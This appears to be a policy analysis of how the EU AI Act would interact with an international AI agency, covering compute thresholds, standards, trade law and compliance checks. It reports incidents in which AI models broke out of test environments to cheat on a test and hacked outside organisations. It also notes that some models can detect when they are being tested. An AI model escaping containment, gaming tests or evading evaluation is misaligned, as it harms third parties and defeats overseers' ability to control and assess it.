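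The two sets of harms overlap in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Article 3 defines systemic risk broadly enough to include threats to public health, public security and society as a whole, and the recitals mention models that train other models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document providers can follow to show compliance, also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The EU therefore covers nearly every kind of harm that an agency would, and many others. But a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and Article 55 requires providers to assess such risks at EU level. A danger confined to another continent fits that definition poorly, whereas a global agency would have no reason to treat it differently from one in Europe.

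The AI Act and the proposals for an international agency differ more in what they would regulate than in the harms they address. The Act regulates systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It has no rules on who may own AI chips, and a company can buy large numbers of them without telling the Commission. An agency like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023 would mostly monitor things the Act does not regulate. It would track computing power and energy use, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material rather than the electricity reactors make from it.

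The Act excludes AI systems only if they are "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 2*. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a hospital, the Act still covers the hospital's version. The exclusion also mentions only systems, so the duties attached to a commercial model arguably still apply when a defence ministry builds on it. The exclusion can be hard to apply to police work, which often concerns both national security, which the Act leaves to member states, and public security, which it doesn't. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that this will cause legal uncertainty.

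EU lawmakers considered public international law the "more appropriate" framework for military AI, according to Recital 24 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A treaty could therefore cover military AI, but creating an international agency would not automatically do so. If the treaty also exempted armed forces, a government could move its most dangerous training run into a defence laboratory. Without that exemption, inspectors would need access to some of the most secret sites in the world, which few governments are likely to allow.

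### How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

Companies and regulators measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it has one narrow skill.

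The Act presumes systemic risk at a level one hundred times higher, above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can estimate where its model will land with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter during training.

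| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

Only the second model's provider has to meet the extra duties in Article 55, although that model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the first.

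The Act has two ways to correct such results. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties stay in place, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, the quality of the data, the results of capability tests and the number of business users. The Commission has said that autonomy or the ability to use tools can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

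### Why compute is an imperfect measure of danger

Compute became the trigger because it is convenient. Developers have to plan large training runs months ahead, so they know how much compute a model will use before it exists, and regulators can compare that figure with hardware records. The Commission's guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but the most suitable approach at present, partly because many companies need a cheap way to check their own status.

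Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, which depends on what the resulting model can do. Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers get the same abilities with less compute. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the threshold, although it is much larger than either model in the example. Training compute also doesn't reflect what a company does after training, such as letting the model reason for longer or connecting it to the internet.

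The threshold also becomes outdated as models grow. Lawmakers agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, when few models had reached it. Developers have since trained far larger models, so the presumption now covers some that are well behind the frontier, although lawmakers meant the category to move with the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold or add other benchmarks by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

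A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, as Pistillo quotes it, has one for the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Such a threshold is much closer to what people worry about, but harder to apply. Test results come only after much of the training is over, when someone could already steal the model. They also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model that fails a task with simple instructions may succeed with better tools. And the company that runs the tests usually has a commercial interest in the result.

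The September call would have states meet when models cross capability thresholds, whereas the EU's threshold is based on training compute, so an agency and the EU could easily disagree about a particular model. A small model that is unusually capable at chemistry might concern the agency but fall below the EU's threshold, while a large but mediocre one would exceed the threshold without concerning the agency. The two methods don't have to conflict, because the Commission can also designate models based on their capabilities. A sensible combination would use compute to decide which models need testing and capabilities to decide what should happen next.

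### One model from training to later modification

Suppose a developer in California trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares the Act with an agency that has authority over development. Only some of the proposals would create such an agency.

| Stage | AI Act | Agency with authority over development |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Binds if the developer goes on to release the model in the EU; otherwise probably does not | Could require the developer to declare the run and let inspectors check it |
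| Internal testing | Same as for training | Could set containment rules and require outside evaluators |
| Internal use | Disputed; depends partly on whether staff use the model in the EU | Could apply once the model crosses a capability threshold |
| Release | All the duties of Articles 53 and 55 apply if the release includes the EU | Could require approval, or leave release to regional and national regulators |
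| Later modification | The developer's duties continue; another company takes on its own duties if it changes the model enough | Could require new tests whenever capabilities jump, whoever made the change |

If the developer plans a European release, the Act covers development well before release. The developer should estimate the model's compute before the large training run begins, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start then. The Commission treats the start of that run as the start of the model's lifecycle, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

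In the weeks or months before a model is released, the developer's staff may use it to write code, review security or help build its successor. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public did, and Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If a developer releases a model only in the United States, people elsewhere face many of the same dangers, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models may never apply.

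After a model is released in Europe, any changes its developer makes, however large, count as part of the same model's lifecycle. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider of it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In this example that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than it took to train the 120-billion-parameter model above. Dangerous changes can take far less compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that quickly changed the capabilities of downloadable models with modest data and nowhere near a third of the compute. An agency that relied on capability thresholds would be more likely to notice such changes, provided that someone told it about the modified model.

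### Does the Act cover work before release?

The entries for training, testing and internal use are uncertain because some provisions of the Act exclude research and testing, while others cover a model's whole lifecycle.

The argument that the Act does not cover models kept inside the laboratory rests on its definitions. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Article 3 also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which can include a company's own use, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. On this reading, a model that never leaves the laboratory is not legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not bind anyone.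 In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Commission's first requests for information, Zhang Ying argues that this is a structural gap, left by lawmakers who had finished models in mind.

Other duties suggest that the rules apply before a model is released. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27* by the law firm Freshfields. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The notification rule also supports this reading, because a duty to tell the Commission that a model *will* qualify makes little sense if nothing applies until release.

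These provisions are easier to reconcile if one separates models that a company eventually releases from those it never releases. Pistillo draws much the same distinction. The lifecycle duties can apply to the early stages of a model that reaches the European market without regulating every laboratory experiment as a product. But a developer that cancels a release after finding something alarming in a test may also take the model out of the Act's scope, even though a regulator would particularly want to know about a model too dangerous to sell.

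Whether the Act covers internal use is less clear. Pistillo's most persuasive argument relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies rarely use a bare model. They add an interface, tools and access to files, which makes it a system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, so giving staff in a Paris office a coding assistant built on the model might count. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would strangely cover weaker AI inside a company but exempt the most capable.

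The same recital weakens this argument by exempting a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption probably does not cover a model that helps to build the company's next product, but it may cover one that summarises meetings.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, between small experiments under controlled conditions and research to develop a product. That standard would exempt a small model that researchers train to study deceptive behaviour, but not a model that improves the company's own training methods. Pistillo concedes that the comparison is weak, since some purely scientific projects, such as CERN's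 particle collider, are enormous.

Even on Pistillo's broad reading, the Act would arguably not cover testing before any deployment, internal or external, or a model that only staff in California use and whose output never reaches the EU. Pistillo considers the question open, and the Commission's guidelines cannot settle it because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

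### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then its latest public model, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). They were looking for a way to cheat on the test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models downloaded four private code repositories. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and staff did not stop the evaluation after an alert in June.

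The law is fairly clear for Sol, which was on the market. OpenAI's duties as its provider therefore already applied, although the Commission could not enforce them until twelve days after the disclosure. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model goes on the market, so it does not cover the test of Sol. For the test, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse harmful requests, but under the guidelines a developer's own changes do not create a new model.

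Almost none of this reasoning applies to the unreleased model, which OpenAI described as mainly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI was testing the model and had not put it on the market. The Commission might still argue that it was a later version of a released model, if both came from the same large training run. Whether EU law applied would then depend on which training run produced the model, which outsiders usually cannot see.

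Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. That conclusion is plausible because Sol was involved. If the unreleased model had acted alone, with the same consequences for Hugging Face, the duty to report would have been much harder to establish. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, but companies can also disclose incidents voluntarily.

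The Commission has since opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unresolved whether the rules cover models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. Virkkunen's claim that the Act is enough to deal with rogue AI therefore depends on an interpretation that the Court has not yet confirmed.

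The containment standards that the 400 scientists want would avoid the problem, because they would apply to advanced models under test whether or not anyone planned to sell them. But a law can cover models at that stage without an international agency. California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, and an Illinois law lists development among its triggers, although Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties in both states still arise at deployment. The EU could amend its law in the same direction, but acting alone it could not easily bind a laboratory that has no customers, staff or users in Europe.

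### Is the AI Act truly risk-based?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act are not risk-based. He thinks risk-based regulation means weighing risks against benefits, relying on evidence and judging applications case by case. The Act instead uses fixed lists that came out of political bargaining. These lists cover some harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset for a sensitive use, but leave out autonomous weapons.

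His objection to the rules on general-purpose models goes further. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, which are hard to estimate without knowing how people will use a model. He argues that systemic risk is a different idea, concerning effects on the market or society as a whole. He also considers the compute threshold arbitrary, partly because smaller models can be as risky as larger ones and partly because France and Germany lobbied to keep the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

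Some of these complaints have good answers. Autonomous weapons are missing mainly because defence is largely a matter for the member states, so their absence is little evidence of how dangerous lawmakers thought them. The provider of a duplicate finder can use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, though Ebers replies that it still has to justify and document its use of the exemption. Case-by-case assessment could also leave a small company waiting for a regulator or a court to determine its duties, which it could learn quickly from a list.

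The demand for evidence is reasonable for hiring software, which employers have used for years, but much less so for catastrophes. No one has statistics on how often AI systems help start pandemics, and a regulator that waited for them would act too late. The Hugging Face incident also weakens the argument that rules should be based on how AI is used. The models had no customer and no intended use beyond the test, and the harm came from what they could do. Rules on models, including unreleased ones, address that kind of danger more directly than rules on uses.

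Ebers's argument about the threshold is stronger. His remedy is modest, since the Commission already has the power to revise the figure and supplement it with benchmarks. His account of how lawmakers chose the figure should also make an international agency wary of copying it. Two governments influenced the choice to protect their own companies, so the figure is a poor starting point for negotiations with countries that have other companies to protect.

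### A division of labour with a disputed border

The EU's rules and an agency's can coexist despite most of their differences in scope. The EU can regulate hiring software while an agency monitors chips, and a company facing two thresholds can meet both by following whichever rule is stricter for its model. The rules would conflict only if one body forbade what the other required. An agency might, for instance, forbid a risky test until the developer had secured the test environment. The developer could still do the adversarial testing that the Act requires, though the test and perhaps the release would be delayed.

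The more serious legal difficulty concerns development. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act allows it. If a treaty obliged France to license large training runs, a French developer could argue that EU law prohibits the requirement. France could answer that the recital mentions systems, not models, and that Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the Act, leaving governments free to regulate it.

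France's answer relies on the same exclusion that OpenAI could use to keep its unreleased model outside the Commission's authority. A narrow reading of the Act therefore leaves a larger gap in EU law for an agency to fill. Under a broad reading, the AI Office would have authority over many laboratories before release, so an agency would add most where developers have no link to the European market.

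## Who sets the technical standards

The AI Act contains little technical detail about what a model's provider must do, even where the AI Office clearly has authority over the model. Standards bodies supply that detail for high-risk systems, and a voluntary code supplies it for general-purpose models. An international agency's standards would have to enter EU law through one of these channels or through new legislation.

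### From a legal duty to a test

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider of a hiring program to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. If the program shortlists 40% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, the women's rate is three quarters of the men's. US agencies have treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign since 1978, so they would probably look more closely at this program. The AI Act has no such figure, so somebody has to decide which groups to compare, on what data, and how large a gap matters.

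In the EU, a committee of experts makes most of these choices. The Commission sends a request to CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, with observers from Japan and Canada. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards.

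National bodies then open the draft to public comment and vote on it, and they normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. Once published, the standard gains special legal status only if the Commission checks it against the Act, is satisfied, and publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof in practice, because an authority that suspects a breach has to show that the product does not comply. Providers can ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance themselves.

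Private bodies therefore write much of what companies will treat as law. A campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission replied that participants share these documents among themselves, and cited data protection and copyright as reasons not to publish the minutes. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of the finished standards, but suggested ways to make the process more open. The Commission's final review is a real safeguard against a standard that contradicts the Act, but a weaker one against a committee that picks the more convenient of two lawful tests.

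### Late standards and the 2026 delay

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so JTC 21 began work on requirements that could still change. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

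In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its public enquiry, and to leave the remaining comments for the next edition. They called the step "exceptional and temporary" in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

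The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and has carried the presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning how a provider organises, documents and checks its work. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a biased hiring program. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says, "This standard changes everything." The other requested standards were still under development in October.

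The draft standard on risk management illustrates how tight the new timetable is. Germany's standards body closed its public enquiry on the draft on 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). The enquiry on EN 18286 ended on 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and the standard's reference appeared in the *Official Journal* almost nine months later. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would be ready in early August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties begin. A failed vote could use up those four months, and the new start date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

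The lack of harmonised standards helped delay the high-risk duties, which lawmakers had designed around such standards. The duties for general-purpose models had no harmonised standards either, but they began on schedule because providers had another document to work from.

### The Code of Practice

By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research notes. Providers use the Code of Practice instead. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from around a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

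Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives its signatories no presumption of conformity. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law, and give it "general validity within the Union". The EU removed this power, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. According to the amending regulation, codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. This makes the Code easier to update, but the Commission can no longer extend it to a company that refuses to sign.

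### International standards and trade law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, and the United States and China take part in both. Under arrangements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, Europe can adopt an international standard in full or develop one jointly. One example is ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard on logging by AI systems.

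The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the Act, but some of the important ones do not. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, has different aims and definitions from Article 17, so the Commission asked for EN 18286. ISO's general guidance defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", usually those of the organisation applying the standard, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to other people. A company could manage its own legal and commercial risks well under ISO's definition while its software treated applicants badly. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Under Article 40, standard-writers are to take account of international standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests", which gives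 them grounds to reject those that are not.

By contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Governments must also avoid restricting trade more than necessary. The EU lost a dispute over the first requirement in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, and Peru, which exports another, successfully relied on an international food standard that allowed the name with a qualifier.

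A containment standard might not have the same force in trade law, for two reasons. The agreement covers goods, such as a medical device with AI inside it, but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO rules on technical standards for services are looser. The standard must also come from a body open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to recognise standards from an organisation that new countries could join only by invitation. An agency founded by a closed group of states would probably fail the same test. Opening it to every WTO member would give its standards more weight against the EU, at least for goods.

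### How a containment standard could reach a European provider

Suppose an international agency adopts a containment standard like the one the 400 scientists requested in October 2026. Developers would have to test dangerous models on machines with no route to outside networks, and an independent monitor would have to be able to halt the test. How could this standard become binding on a Paris company that sells a model with systemic risk, if no treaty already obliged the EU to apply it?

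Article 55 is a starting point because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The estimates below are extrapolations from earlier cases.

| Route | Who decides | Rough time | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The Commission makes a request, CEN and CENELEC draft, and the Commission publishes the reference | Up to three and a half years, as for EN 18286; less if ISO and IEC adopt the text first | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity |
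| Revised Code of Practice | Experts and companies draft at the AI Office's invitation; the Commission assesses the result after consulting member states | Under a year | A commitment for signatories; others must show an adequate alternative |
| Commission act: common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Two years or more, because a request for standards must fail first | Presumption of conformity; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution |
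| Commission act: common rules in place of an inadequate code | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Six to twelve months | Binds every provider of the models concerned |
| Amendment of the AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months, as for the Digital Omnibus, to more than three years, as for the original Act | Binds every provider in its scope, and could expressly cover unreleased models |

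The revised Code is the most likely route, since most of the companies concerned have already signed and the AI Office needs no new powers. However, a company could leave the Code instead of accepting the new text. Common rules would bind companies that refuse to sign, but under Article 56 the Commission can adopt them only if the AI Office finds the existing Code inadequate. The quickest way to bind those companies would therefore require the EU to criticise a document it endorsed in 2025. Common specifications would not be quicker at present, because the Commission can adopt them only after the relevant standardisation request has failed, and it has not yet made that request.

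The agency's standard could also have some effect before the EU adopts it. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If most leading laboratories already followed the agency's standard, the AI Office could treat it as evidence of what competent testing looks like. A court might disagree, particularly because a duty to evaluate a model does not obviously include sealing off the machines it runs on.

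### Does the EU's early start help or hinder global rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies may follow the rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and governments may copy them into their own laws. Supporters of the AI Act argue that an international agency could start from a text that companies and regulators have already tried out, instead of negotiating every definition from scratch.

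Whether companies apply a rule worldwide depends on whether they can confine it to Europe. They can easily show a warning label only to European users, but they cannot train the same model in a contained laboratory for Europe and an open one for everyone else. A containment rule should therefore spread further than most. A developer can still keep its product out of Europe. In 2025, for example, Meta withheld the licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models from companies based in the EU.

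Governments have been less willing to copy the Act than its drafters hoped. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) finds that the idea of risk-based regulation is spreading, but unevenly and often without binding duties. Among the major AI economies, South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Vietnam passed a law with tiers of risk in December 2025. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, promotes AI and contains no penalties.

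Canada proposed the rules closest to the EU's, then dropped them. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, although Coringrato's survey that July still describes it as pending. The Trump administration revoked the previous US administration's order on AI risk in 2025. Britain has preferred to let existing regulators apply general principles. China regulates heavily, requiring security assessments and filings for public-facing generative AI, but its rules prioritise social stability and state control. Its generative AI measures also took effect before the EU adopted the AI Act.

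The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* attributes some of this limited influence to the law itself. It assesses nine malicious uses of AI and judges that the Act covers one extensively, four partly and four hardly at all. EU lawmakers left many of these gaps on purpose because other EU laws already deal with fraud or cybercrime, but a country that copies the AI Act does not get those laws with it. The count is now slightly out of date, since the July 2026 bans cover some of the abusive images that Elcano found the Act did not address. It also gives little weight to Article 55, the part of the Act that an agency would be most likely to borrow.

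Critics of early regional rules have three main worries. The first is fragmentation. The Californian model from the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but falls below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used in South Korea and in California's own law, so its developer could owe the EU a full set of evaluations and the others much less. The second is that early rules become hard to change. Once companies have paid for one set of tests and officials have built a department around it, both have reasons to resist a different set, even a better one. The third is that Europe exports its values along with its technical rules. Elcano reports that some civil society organisations in South Africa worry about following European approaches to digital regulation uncritically.

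These objections apply much more to the high-risk tier than to the rules for frontier models. The tier rests on European judgements about work, policing and welfare, and its standards take years to change. The Code's chapter on safety and security is newer, easier to revise and closer to existing practice elsewhere. California, for example, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate international standards. An agency could plausibly use the Code's chapter as a starting text and leave the rest of the AI Act alone. It would still need to give other governments a real chance to rewrite the text, or China in particular would have little reason to accept something drafted in Brussels.

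### Floor or ceiling

An international standard can be a floor, meaning governments must require at least that much, or a ceiling, meaning they may not require more. If the agency's containment standard were a floor, the EU could accept it and also require developers to tell people whose data had leaked during a test. The EU could not add that duty if the standard were a ceiling.

An international standard can indirectly become a ceiling on safety rules, even though few governments would sign a treaty that openly forbade stricter ones. Under trade law, the EU might have to justify any stricter rule for goods as necessary for a legitimate aim. The agreement on technical barriers to trade lists health and safety as examples of such aims, but not fundamental rights. Because the list is open-ended, the EU could still rely on fundamental rights, but with less certainty of winning. Mutual recognition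 could also create a ceiling, because if the EU agreed to accept any model that had passed the agency's test, its own additional test would lose most of its purpose.

Developers have a reasonable argument for a ceiling. One worldwide test costs less than several, and scarce evaluators could study new dangers instead of repeating old work. That argument is strongest for narrow technical questions, such as how to isolate a test machine, and much weaker for the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which certain organisations must carry out before they use a high-risk system. The AI Office is still consulting on a template for that assessment, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An agency concerned with catastrophes would have no equivalent, so a ceiling that covered all AI regulation would remove this protection without replacing it.

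The EU could guard against this by seeking a clause that allows wider protection, like the one in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and by limiting the agency's mandate to frontier safety. Neither would settle every conflict over rights, because a minimum standard can also demand too much. A strict containment standard might require developers to record everything their researchers do, vet employees' private lives or keep users' conversations for years to detect misuse. EU privacy law could forbid some of that. Permission to exceed the standard would not help a company in Paris that could not lawfully meet it. The agency's rules would therefore also need an exception for fundamental rights or a less intrusive way to comply.

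## How compliance is checked and incidents are reported

A containment standard is of little use if nobody can tell whether developers follow it. A company might certify that its test machines have no route to the internet, unaware that an engineer has left a connection open to download software. EU law relies mainly on the company to find and report a fault like this. The IAEA designed its safeguards for states that might be lying, so its inspectors look for evidence that is hard for a state to fake.

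### High-risk systems

Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the provider of the hiring program will carry out its own conformity assessment under Annex VI of the AI Act. It has to check that its quality management system meets Article 17, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It can then sign the declaration of conformity. A national authority can later demand the documentation and the training data, but it can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other methods have failed.

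The provider of a facial-recognition system must have it assessed by a notified body unless the provider has applied harmonised standards. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation. It can also examine the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and it carries out periodic audits during that time.

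Outside assessment is only partly independent, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, so it hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of trouble. Lawmakers have since made surprise audits compulsory for medical devices.

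Self-assessment is still defensible for hiring software, because thousands of companies will make it, few of them have a reason to deceive anyone, and there are not enough qualified assessors to examine them all. The argument is weaker for the handful of companies that build frontier models.

### Models with systemic risk

The provider of a model with systemic risk also does most of the checking. It runs the evaluations that Article 55 requires and documents the test results, the training time and computation, and the energy consumed. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable before it releases the model.

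Signatories also promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could become important, since few organisations can test, for example, whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

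If the AI Office doubts what a provider has told it, it can send a formal request for information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the provider risks a fine for a misleading answer. Under Article 92, the office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, but only if the provider's information was insufficient or the office is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that supports this work, and an alert from the panel can trigger an evaluation.

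To evaluate a model, the office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. API access is convenient but lets the developer control what testers see. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI developer could connect the regulator to a safer version of its model, and researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being tested. To rule out a substitution, testers would need proof that the model they are testing is the one that customers or staff use.

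The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Earlier in the year, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Either figure is a small fraction of the IAEA's more than 250 inspectors, although the unit also has far fewer sites to cover.

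### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

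In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic about its models, which had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk notes.

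In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) suggests that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission had used its right to ask questions, but more than four months after the incidents became public it had not announced an evaluation of either company's models.

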